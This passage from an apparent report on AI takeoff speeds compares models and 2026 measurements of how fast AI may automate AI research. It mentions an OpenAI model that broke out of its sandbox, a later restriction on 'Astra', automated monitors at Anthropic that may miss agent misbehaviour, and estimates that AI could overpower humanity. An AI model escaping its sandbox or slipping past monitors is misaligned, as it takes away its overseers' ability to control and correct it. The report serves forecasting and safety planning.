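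While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips. Doubling A then lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A and the rate becomes

A^(λ−β).

Progress speeds up if the **feedback strength**, r = λ/β, is above 1. Feedback strength is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each software doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

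For example, if β is 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months:

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. If the company needs three years to test a safety method, all ten will happen in that time at r = 1.2, six at r = 1, and fewer than five at r = 0.8.

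At r = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, as in Christiano's example, and the equation gives infinitely many doublings in less than four years. In practice, r has to fall as AI approaches the limit of what software can do on a fixed number of chips, and nobody knows how far away that limit is.

The totals also depend on the starting speed. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, the three totals would be about 6, 10 and 20 months. Research that starts fast and slows down can therefore reach a thousandfold improvement sooner than research that starts slowly and speeds up.

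### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers can estimate r from human research, before AI can do all of the work. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for years, r is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software efficiency doubles every eight months and effort doubles every twelve, efficiency doubles one and a half times for each doubling of effort, so r is 1.5.

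*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, collected Epoch AI's estimates for several fields. Epoch mostly measured how much less computing power or data a program needed over time to do equally well. It measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
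| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson considered image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI. Even there, Epoch's range ran from 0.8 to 2.4.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates by judgement. Measurements of efficiency leave out some of the gains from better prompts and tools, and most of the gains when AI learns to do something it could not do before. They thought that correcting for each omission might raise r by up to a factor of two, which brought their guess to between 1 and 4. But past researchers also had more computing power every year, which may have produced some of the progress, so Eth and Davidson lowered their guess for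 fixed hardware to between 0.5 and 2.

That range allows very different durations. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months, ten doublings take one year at r = 2 and more than 37 years at r = 0.5.

Ho and Whitfill made their own estimates of r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), and these also fell on both sides of 1. They point out that the data on both research effort and its results are poor. The definition of effort alone can change the estimate. If software efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles, r is about 1.6. But if effort includes the computing power for experiments, and total effort triples every year, r is 1.

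### Davidson's model of the window

The basic model starts when AI already does all AI research. To estimate the length of the window, a model must also cover the years when AI does only part of the research. Davidson's 2023 model was one of the first to do this in full, and he summarised its conclusions in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*.

Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a system, adjusted for the efficiency of its software. Doubling the computing power and making the software five times as efficient gives ten times the effective compute. His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do a fifth of them. The window between these two levels lasts 5.7 years if effective compute grows fivefold each year, and two years if it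 grows a hundredfold each year. Davidson expected growth of more than fivefold a year during this period and thought a hundredfold was possible.

The growth comes from larger budgets, better chips and better software. Davidson's model links progress in chips and software to research effort, which increases as AI takes over research tasks. By the time AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy, he expected it to do 20% to 40% of those in AI research. He guessed that this would make research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast, and that the effect would then grow. In his simulations, automation shortened the window by a factor of about 2.5.

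His median estimate was three years. Assuming general AI arrives by 2100, he gave a 10 percent chance that the window lasts less than three months, 25 percent that it lasts less than a year, and 80 percent that it lasts less than ten years. He warned that these probabilities were "very much in flux".

The most worrying number is the 10,000-fold gap. Davidson mentions a comparison with chimpanzees that suggests a much smaller one. A human brain has about three times as many connections as a chimpanzee's, and training a model three times as large takes roughly ten times as much computing power. If chimpanzees could not do a fifth of human cognitive work even if they had evolved for it, the gap might be only tenfold. At tenfold growth a year, the window would then last one year instead of four.

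However, this treats intelligence as a single scale, and AI's strengths are very uneven. It can do many tasks through memory, speed and huge amounts of practice, which may not help much with the rest. Davidson notes that people may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked on farms, without getting close to automating all of them.

The result also depends on how hard general AI is to build. Davidson's median assumption was that training it with 2020 software would take 10³⁶ calculations. When he lowered this to about 10³¹, the chance of a window shorter than three years rose from 50 to 70 percent, and the chance of one shorter than a year rose from 25 to 40 percent. On this model, people who expect general AI soon should usually expect a shorter window too.

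The company's engineers might prefer to start counting when AI can do a fifth of AI research, because they would notice this first. Davidson gave a 30 percent chance that AI would go from a fifth of AI research to all of it within three years, and a 70 percent chance within ten. This interval is longer because he expected AI to take over AI research earlier than the rest of the economy. A company that begins testing bounded AI researchers once AI can do a fifth of AI research has more time than one that waits for AI to spread through other industries.

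### After AI takes over the research

Later models focus on the end of the window and what follows. Eth and Davidson start their model when AI can do all AI research and assume the number of chips stays fixed from then on. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so after training the same chips could run hundreds of thousands of copies. Eth and Davidson expected this number to reach millions within a few years. The first such systems might have to think for so long that ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people, but efficiency would improve. The authors thought the extra labour might cut the doubling time of AI software from about six months to one or two months.

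Suppose the software's doubling time falls to one month. Eth and Davidson set λ at 1, so if r is 0.7, β is about 1.4 and each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. The software still doubles five times in ten months and becomes about 30 times better. They compare this very roughly to current yearly progress from software, chips and spending combined, although AI would by then be able to do all AI research. Even feedback too weak to sustain itself could therefore give the company a difficult first year. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

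Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the size of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They guessed that it had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. A reader objected that half the inputs to one important estimate came from asking five employees of AI laboratories to guess, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. This worry is reasonable for all these models, because the equations help a forecaster make consistent guesses but don't make those guesses more accurate.

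The *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts a little earlier. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and has three stages. AI first takes over coding, then research taste, which is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. In the last stage, AI improves to superintelligence, meaning it is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

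In this model, better research taste can produce an intelligence explosion without more chips, because an AI with better taste learns more from the same experiments. Progress speeds up if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's settings, this had a 38 percent chance of happening, and the median run took five years to go from automated coding to superintelligence. Lifland's own median was two years and Kokotajlo's was one and a half, because both judged that the model left out reasons for faster progress.

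The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, partly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed some of that change. Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later 2026 update shortened the group's forecasts slightly again.

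These dates depend heavily on whether the length of coding tasks that AI can do will grow at a steady or increasing pace. According to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), hosted by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, changing this one setting could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model, which produces the 2032 date in the title, does not separate research taste from coding, so its author treats it as a forecast of when AI will take over research, not of how fast AI would improve afterwards.

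### What could slow the loop

If a company has a million AI researchers but only enough chips to run a hundred experiments at a time, most of the researchers will have to wait. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu examined how far AI companies could replace computing power with labour. They used changes in the relative prices of the two, because a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more of whichever becomes cheaper.

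Two versions of the model gave opposite answers on whether a fixed number of chips could stop an intelligence explosion. In the basic version, labour was a good substitute for computing power, so a fixed number of chips need not stop one. The second version accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading models, and in it the company needed labour and computing power in nearly fixed proportions. The data were limited and do not settle which version is right.

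Suppose a shortage of chips keeps research effort constant, however many AI researchers the company runs. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes a year, the third takes two years, and all ten together take more than 500 years.

Better software could ease the shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. If the company can train the same test model with a tenth of the computing power, it can run ten times as many tests. But this helps only if small tests show what will happen in large models. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that software has improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, at about 2.5 times a year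 compared with 1.5. Some improvements may therefore be useless until the company has more chips.

Tasks that only people can do are another brake. METR (2026) used a simple formula to work out what faster coding does for research as a whole. If coding takes up a share s of researchers' time and AI multiplies the amount of code by M, while other work gets no faster, research output rises by a factor of

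M^s.

Anthropic has reported a roughly eightfold increase in code. If researchers spend half their time coding, an eightfold increase would multiply their output by √8, or about 2.8, assuming that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If it cannot, output would rise by a factor of only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8.

As AI improves, the share of tasks that only people can do should shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates this effect from efficiency gains, which let more copies of an AI run on the same chips. If people still had to do a tenth of the work and no amount of other work could replace it, unlimited AI labour would make research at most ten times as fast. More copies of the same AI would not raise this limit, but a better AI that cut the human share to a twentieth would double it. The paper leaves out the shortage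 of computing power for experiments.

AI may also use up the improvements it is good at finding. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps a farmer pick apples. The robot picks the low apples, which looks impressive at first but is little evidence that it can reach the high ones.

A METR test gives some support to this idea. It used a public contest in which people train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated very roughly that each further 1 percent speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. METR gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a speed-up of about 4 percent. The models started from a version that people had already greatly improved,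 and made only small contributions. However, OpenAI's internal model, the one that broke out of its sandbox, later found a significant improvement in a similar challenge. The limits the test found in these six models may therefore not last.

Training each new model also takes time, often months for the most powerful ones. If every generation needed a three-month training run, the company could produce at most four generations a year, whatever the value of r. But it could use better software to shorten the runs. In Eth and Davidson's example, a developer could use a 30-fold gain in efficiency to make a run three times shorter and still give the model ten times more effective training. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

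Businesses and public services would take longer to adopt AI than developers would take to build it. Davidson expected about ten years between AI doing 20 percent of economic tasks in practice and AI doing more than 95 percent, assuming it was safe. New technologies usually take decades to affect economic growth, workers resist replacement, and people are cautious about handing important decisions to AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this more strongly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit.

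Slow adoption gives a hospital more time to prepare, but it gives little extra time to a company that builds AI. The company can use a better AI researcher as soon as testing is done, without the agreement of customers or regulators. Slow adoption could even remove a warning, as in Yudkowsky's example of the driving AI still waiting for approval. Davidson gave about a 15 percent chance that AI would be able to overpower humanity before it was adding $3 trillion a year to the economy. He also pointed out that an AI acting against people's wishes would not wait for them to adopt it.

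Companies and governments could also slow the loop deliberately. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies measure how fast their software improves and not exceed a limit, such as five times the recent pace, without special precautions, including strong protection against theft and outside approval for the most important decisions. Rules based on chip counts would not be enough, because a software explosion needs no new chips.

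### Is the loop already self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and other researchers, tried to find out how strong the loop is now. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI would keep speeding up AI progress after computing power and the number of human researchers stopped growing.

The basic model assumes that doubling the software level doubles research effort. This makes sense if AI does all the research, but today people still do much of it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replace the assumption with two quantities that researchers can try to measure. The loop sustains itself if

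r × (extra research effort per point of AI capability) × (extra capability from better software)

is greater than 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score.

They set r at 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. For the last factor, they used the relation between computing power and index scores. Multiplying computing power by about 2.7 goes with a gain of roughly 6.5 points, and they assumed that better software helps as much as more computing power. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

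To estimate the actual figure, they looked at what Anthropic's engineers had gained from Claude. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09.

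Each index point therefore added about 9 percent to research effort, below the 15 percent the loop needs. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would add about 4.5 points and raise research effort by about 47 percent, but the loop needs that effort to roughly double.

They consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate because it is self-reported. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Even a doubling would mean only about 4 percent per point. Speeding up engineers also adds less to research than it appears to, because research depends on computing power too.

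But the gain per point could have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have added about 19 percent, more than the loop needs. The value of r is also uncertain. The paper cites one estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year. If effort still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the loop would need only about 7 percent per point, less than the estimated 9 percent. But effort has probably been growing faster too, which would lower r again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

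The available numbers therefore best support the conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but a few reasonable changes would reverse it. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), called the calculation "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They want AI companies to publish how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers, and how much of their technical progress comes from AI.

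A self-sustaining acceleration might also do less than its name suggests. AI could get very good at optimising software, where a computer can check the result, while improving more slowly at other work. The window between narrow and general capability would then stay open even though AI research was speeding up. Or AI might speed up only part of AI development. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, training becomes only 1.8 times cheaper. However much AI improves that process, it can't cut the total cost by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts that fade, unless AI also learns to improve the other parts.

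AI progress can stay fast without a self-sustaining loop, because companies keep hiring people and buying chips. Revenue from AI also pays for more chips, which lead to better AI and more revenue. This loop probably works more slowly than the one through software, since somebody has to build the data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

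### The durations compared

Only Davidson's three-year estimate measures the window. Most of the other estimates cover a period that starts later and ends when AI is far beyond human ability, so a short duration in those rows does not mean the window is short.

| Model | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model, β = 1 and a first doubling of 6 months | AI does all AI research on fixed hardware | Software about 1,000 times better | 35 months at r = 1.2; 60 at r = 1; 121 at r = 0.8 |
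| Davidson, whole economy | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do all of them | Median of about 3 years |
| Davidson, AI research only | AI can do 20% of AI research | AI can do all of it | 30% chance of under 3 years; 70% chance of under 10 |
| Davidson, adoption | AI does 20% of economic tasks in practice | AI does more than 95% | About 10 years |
| Davidson, after the window | AI can do all cognitive tasks | AI is far better than people at nearly all of them | Probably under 1 year |
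| Eth and Davidson, r = 0.7 and a first doubling of 1 month | AI does all AI research on fixed hardware | Software about 30 times better | About 10 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI does all AI research | More than 3 years of progress at the earlier pace | About a 60% chance of under 1 year |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's settings | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Median of 5 years |
| AI Futures Project, personal forecasts | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Medians of 2 years (Lifland) and 1.5 years (Kokotajlo) |
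| Cunningham and colleagues | AI research as of 2026 | Self-sustaining acceleration | No duration given; the loop is probably still too weak |

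## Measurements and forecasts of the window as of 2026

The window opens when AI can do a fifth of people's cognitive work. Nobody has measured that share directly, so estimates of progress rely on indirect evidence. Researchers have measured the breadth of AI's abilities, the length of the tasks it can finish and how much AI research it does, and forecasters have estimated when it will become general.

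### Uneven ability

AI's abilities improve at different rates. A model that solves olympiad problems may retain nothing of what a user taught it the day before. A single test therefore cannot show how close AI is to general capability, and one weak ability could keep the window open for years.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) measures this unevenness. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues scored AI models on ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human intelligence that psychologists developed from mental tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a model that scored 100 would be an AGI by their definition.

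| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two releases. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years, which would put AGI in early 2029. But both models scored 0 for storing long-term memories, so there is no progress on that ability to extrapolate. If that score stayed at 0, a model with full marks for everything else would score 90 in total.

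*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average is too forgiving, because exceptional strength in one area can hide a complete lack of ability in another. One alternative is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root. That is too harsh on GPT-5, which gets 0 overall because one of its scores is 0. A single point for memory storage would raise its overall score to about 49 out of 100, which seems far too much. Neither method measures what share of people's work a model can do.

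Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system can be generally intelligent if it cannot retain new information between sessions. Developers work around this by giving models very long inputs or letting them search stored notes. For now, poor memory holds back open-ended agents more than bounded services. The company's AI researcher loses little because it starts each two-day job afresh, whereas an AI that had to run a research programme for three years would lose much more.

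A high score also would not show that a model can work alone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition excludes autonomous agency and leaves unclear whether a model may depend on a person's prompts. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its score does not reflect more than a year of later progress.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures an AI model's **time horizon**, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. METR times human experts on a large set of software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then runs each model on each task about eight times. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and the 50 percent horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. The model may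 need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

| Model | Release | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

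The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026. METR's March correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, METR added Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as placing the model "at the upper end" of what METR can measure without new tasks. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, researchers can't tell from its results whether its horizon is 20 hours or 100.

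The horizon's measured growth rate depends on which years are included. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's January update, which used more models, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Poleg's *Old/New* gives doubling times from later METR fits of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over the whole period. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to October 2024 and estimates it at 40 percent, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time only to five months.

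A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. To get there from 16 hours, the horizon has to double

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 times.

METR evaluated Mythos Preview in March 2026, so the dates below count from then.

| Doubling time | Time until a one-month horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 14 months | May 2027 |
| 207 days | 23 months | February 2028 |

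Even on the slowest of these trends, the company has less than the three years it might need to test a safety method. Sixteen hours is a minimum, and if the true figure was 32, every date moves earlier by one doubling time. But at this level, half of the month-long jobs the company gave its AI researcher would fail. If it wants 80 percent to succeed, and the 80 percent horizon is a fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon, it needs another 2.3 doublings, which adds 7 months on the fastest trend and 16 on the slowest.

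METR also tests only software tasks. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI progress and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It found none in the fourth, which used WeirdML, a set of programming problems on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. However, Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for that measure and could have missed an acceleration. AI might therefore be able to do a month of programming work while still failing at a day's work in some other job, which would keep the window open.

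Sixteen hours is two working days for a person, whereas the company's two-day deadline limits the machine's time. If a system works many times faster than a person, it could finish a month-long human project within that deadline, so the company would also have to limit the amount of work.

### How much AI research AI does

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research. OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, it has met this goal. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

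By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours spent on a useless experiment count the same as eight hours spent finding a better training method.

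The quality of the work is harder to measure. OpenAI found that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities. OpenAI expects the pace of research as a whole to rise less than these figures, because researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks that agents do badly.

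In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tries to directly measure the share of research done by AI, with an index that uses a scale from Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

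Anthropic estimated from Slack messages and other internal records that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The share is over 90 percent if collaboration at AL3 is also counted, and zero if only fully autonomous work is counted. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI rate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

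If AL4 counts as doing the work, AI's share of AI research at Anthropic passed a fifth some time between February and August. Counted from mid-2026, Davidson's estimates for the interval from a fifth to all of AI research give a 30 percent chance that AI can do all of it by mid-2029 and a 70 percent chance by mid-2036. These dates could be too late, because Davidson's interval starts when AI can do a fifth of the research, which may have been before Anthropic used it for that much. The share is also Anthropic's estimate of its own work. Still, it is the best available sign that this interval, the one the company's engineers would notice first, has begun.

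Outsiders have started to check such claims. Globaia summarises METR's review inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, which used internal data, test scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. AI was mostly helping researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

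This is more informative than counting code or running time because METR tried to estimate the speed of progress. METR also used more than staff opinion, which it has good reason to distrust. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from staff surveys. In the same review, METR criticises Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

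There is also contrary evidence. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), sees no improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own figures on rising success rates, unless agents are improving on the jobs researchers choose to give them but not on the hardest ones. Researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more of that work, so the success rate on delegated work can rise faster than ability.

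Anthropic's figures also show how little of this work people see. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. That low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Drexler hoped that people could guide and monitor fast research from outside, but at Anthropic other AI systems already do nearly all of the monitoring.

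### What forecasters expect

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, asks separately about "weakly general" AI and the "first general" AI system. In July 2026, the median dates were August 2028 and October 2032. The harder question is not limited to cognitive work, because it also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. The gap between the two medians has changed over the past year:

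| Date of forecast | Gap between the medians |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | About 5 years 3 months |
| November 2025 | About 5 years 7 months |
| July 2026 | About 4 years 2 months |

It is tempting to treat the latest gap as a forecast that the transition will take four years, but a difference between medians is not a median interval. Suppose there are three equally likely futures:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI | Interval |
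|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2027 | 2035 | 8 years |
| Future B | 2029 | 2030 | 1 year |
| Future C | 2031 | 2032 | 1 year |

The median dates, 2029 and 2032, are three years apart, but the median interval is one year. A company that planned for three years would run out of time in two of the three futures. The groups answering the two Metaculus questions also differ. The gap can also shrink because people expect weakly general AI later, even if they don't expect a faster transition.

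Asking people for the interval itself avoids this problem. Davidson estimated the window this way and gave a median of three years. Similar estimates from a large group of forecasters, with the same start and end points, would be far more useful to the company than two dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, gave 2047.

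Much of the 18-year difference from Metaculus may come from the definition. This panel counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. If AI mastered all but one of these occupations by 2032 and the last in 2050, AGI would arrive in 2050 under this definition. This standard is close to the one for the end of the window, though somewhat more demanding. If the window is opening about now, the experts' median implies that it will last more than 20 years, many times Davidson's estimate. But the institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

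People who work at AI companies tend to expect much faster change. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a probability of at least 60 percent that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement, a view he says he holds reluctantly. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at AI companies. Company staff know what unreleased models can do, but they also have careers and often shares that depend on fast progress, so outsiders have reason to discount their forecasts, though not to ignore them.

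### The September 2026 paper

Chan's co-authors come from several of these groups and include Clark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Eth and Davidson also took part, so the paper does not independently support their earlier models.

The paper's most specific forecast, which Chan and colleagues call a tentative extrapolation, is that AI could complete months-long AI research projects by the middle of 2028. They extend METR's recent trend, in which task length doubles about every three months. The date looks cautious, because five doublings at that rate would raise task length from 16 hours in March 2026 to about 500 hours, or three months of work, by about June 2027. Even if each doubling took five months, task length would reach that level in about April 2028. The forecast therefore allows for a considerable slowdown, but it shares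 the trend's other weaknesses, above all its reliance on software tasks.

They also estimate how fast AI would improve once it did all AI research. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or an r of about 1.4. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling of software quality, and each later one takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take

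4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, AI would improve as much in five weeks as it now does in a year. If r were exactly 1, the nine doublings would take about 40 months. For two of the three fields, the range of plausible values of r extends well below 1. The calculation also leaves out shortages of data and of computing power for experiments.

Chan and colleagues estimate the AI workforce from the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a company can generate. OpenAI can produce about 10¹³ a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 on runs of up to eight hours, the length of a researcher's working day:

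10¹³ / 500,000 = 20 million researchers.

They allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction and assume that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson's warning applies here, because the first such systems might have to think for much longer. The paper also points out that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

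Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital and often has clear measures of success. They add that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. The company could therefore have an AI researcher that can work without its engineers before AI can do most other work in the economy. But if that AI researcher then solved the problems that limit AI in other fields, such as poor long-term memory, the rest of the window could be short.

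The length of the window also depends on whether companies choose to slow down, and OpenAI's recent experience shows that restricting one model may not be enough. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it also required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent in the training work OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. To lengthen the window, a company or government would also have to limit how developers use the freed computing power.
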